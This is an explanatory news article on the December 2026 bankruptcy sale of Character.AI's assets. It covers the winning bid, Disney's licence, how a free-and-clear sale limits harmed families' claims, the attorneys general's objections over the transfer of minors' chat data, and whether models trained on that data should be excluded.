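Character Technologies wanted to sell its app as a working business and said it would close it if nobody made a suitable offer. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the company's auction on 1 December 2026 with a bid of over $32 million for the brand, the app, the AI models and other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The bankruptcy court must still approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

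The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family generally can't sue the buyer over something that happened before the sale. It has to seek a share of the sale money along with other creditors, after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid. If $20 million remained for creditors owed $200 million in total, a family with a valid $5 million claim would receive $500,000. The family could normally still sue Google.

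This rule is meant to leave more money for creditors, since a buyer that inherited every old claim would offer much less, or nothing. But it also lets the app carry on under a new owner while the people it harmed collect a fraction of their losses. The law firm Gibbs Mura filed a new suit against Character Technologies on 13 August 2026, two months before the bankruptcy.

SB 243 applies to whoever operates a companion chatbot in California, so it will also bind Character.AI's buyer. The company's restriction on minors was voluntary, however, and in October 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse it. They asked for nine conditions on any sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract included none of them.

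In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale would transfer private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Smirks and Pangs had opened the bidding at $10 million. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The founders of Smirks and Pangs had incorporated it the day before Character Technologies named it as a bidder. The judge forced the disclosure of who was behind it, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

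The objections seem to have had some effect. Under the terms announced on 2 December, the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. It has also said it is committed to Character.AI's safety standards, but that commitment is no harder to reverse than the original restriction unless the court writes it into the sale order.

Excluding the accounts may not remove what the models learned from them. Character.AI has said that it trains its models on users' conversations, and Kentucky alleges that these included children's personal disclosures. Jones points out that the Federal Trade Commission has dealt with similar cases by ordering companies to destroy the models as well as the data. In 2022 it ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy anything built on information collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme. The attorneys general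 have asked the bankruptcy judge to exclude from the sale any models trained on sensitive data. Excluding them would affect the system more directly than damages do, but it would also lower the sale price and leave less money for the families.
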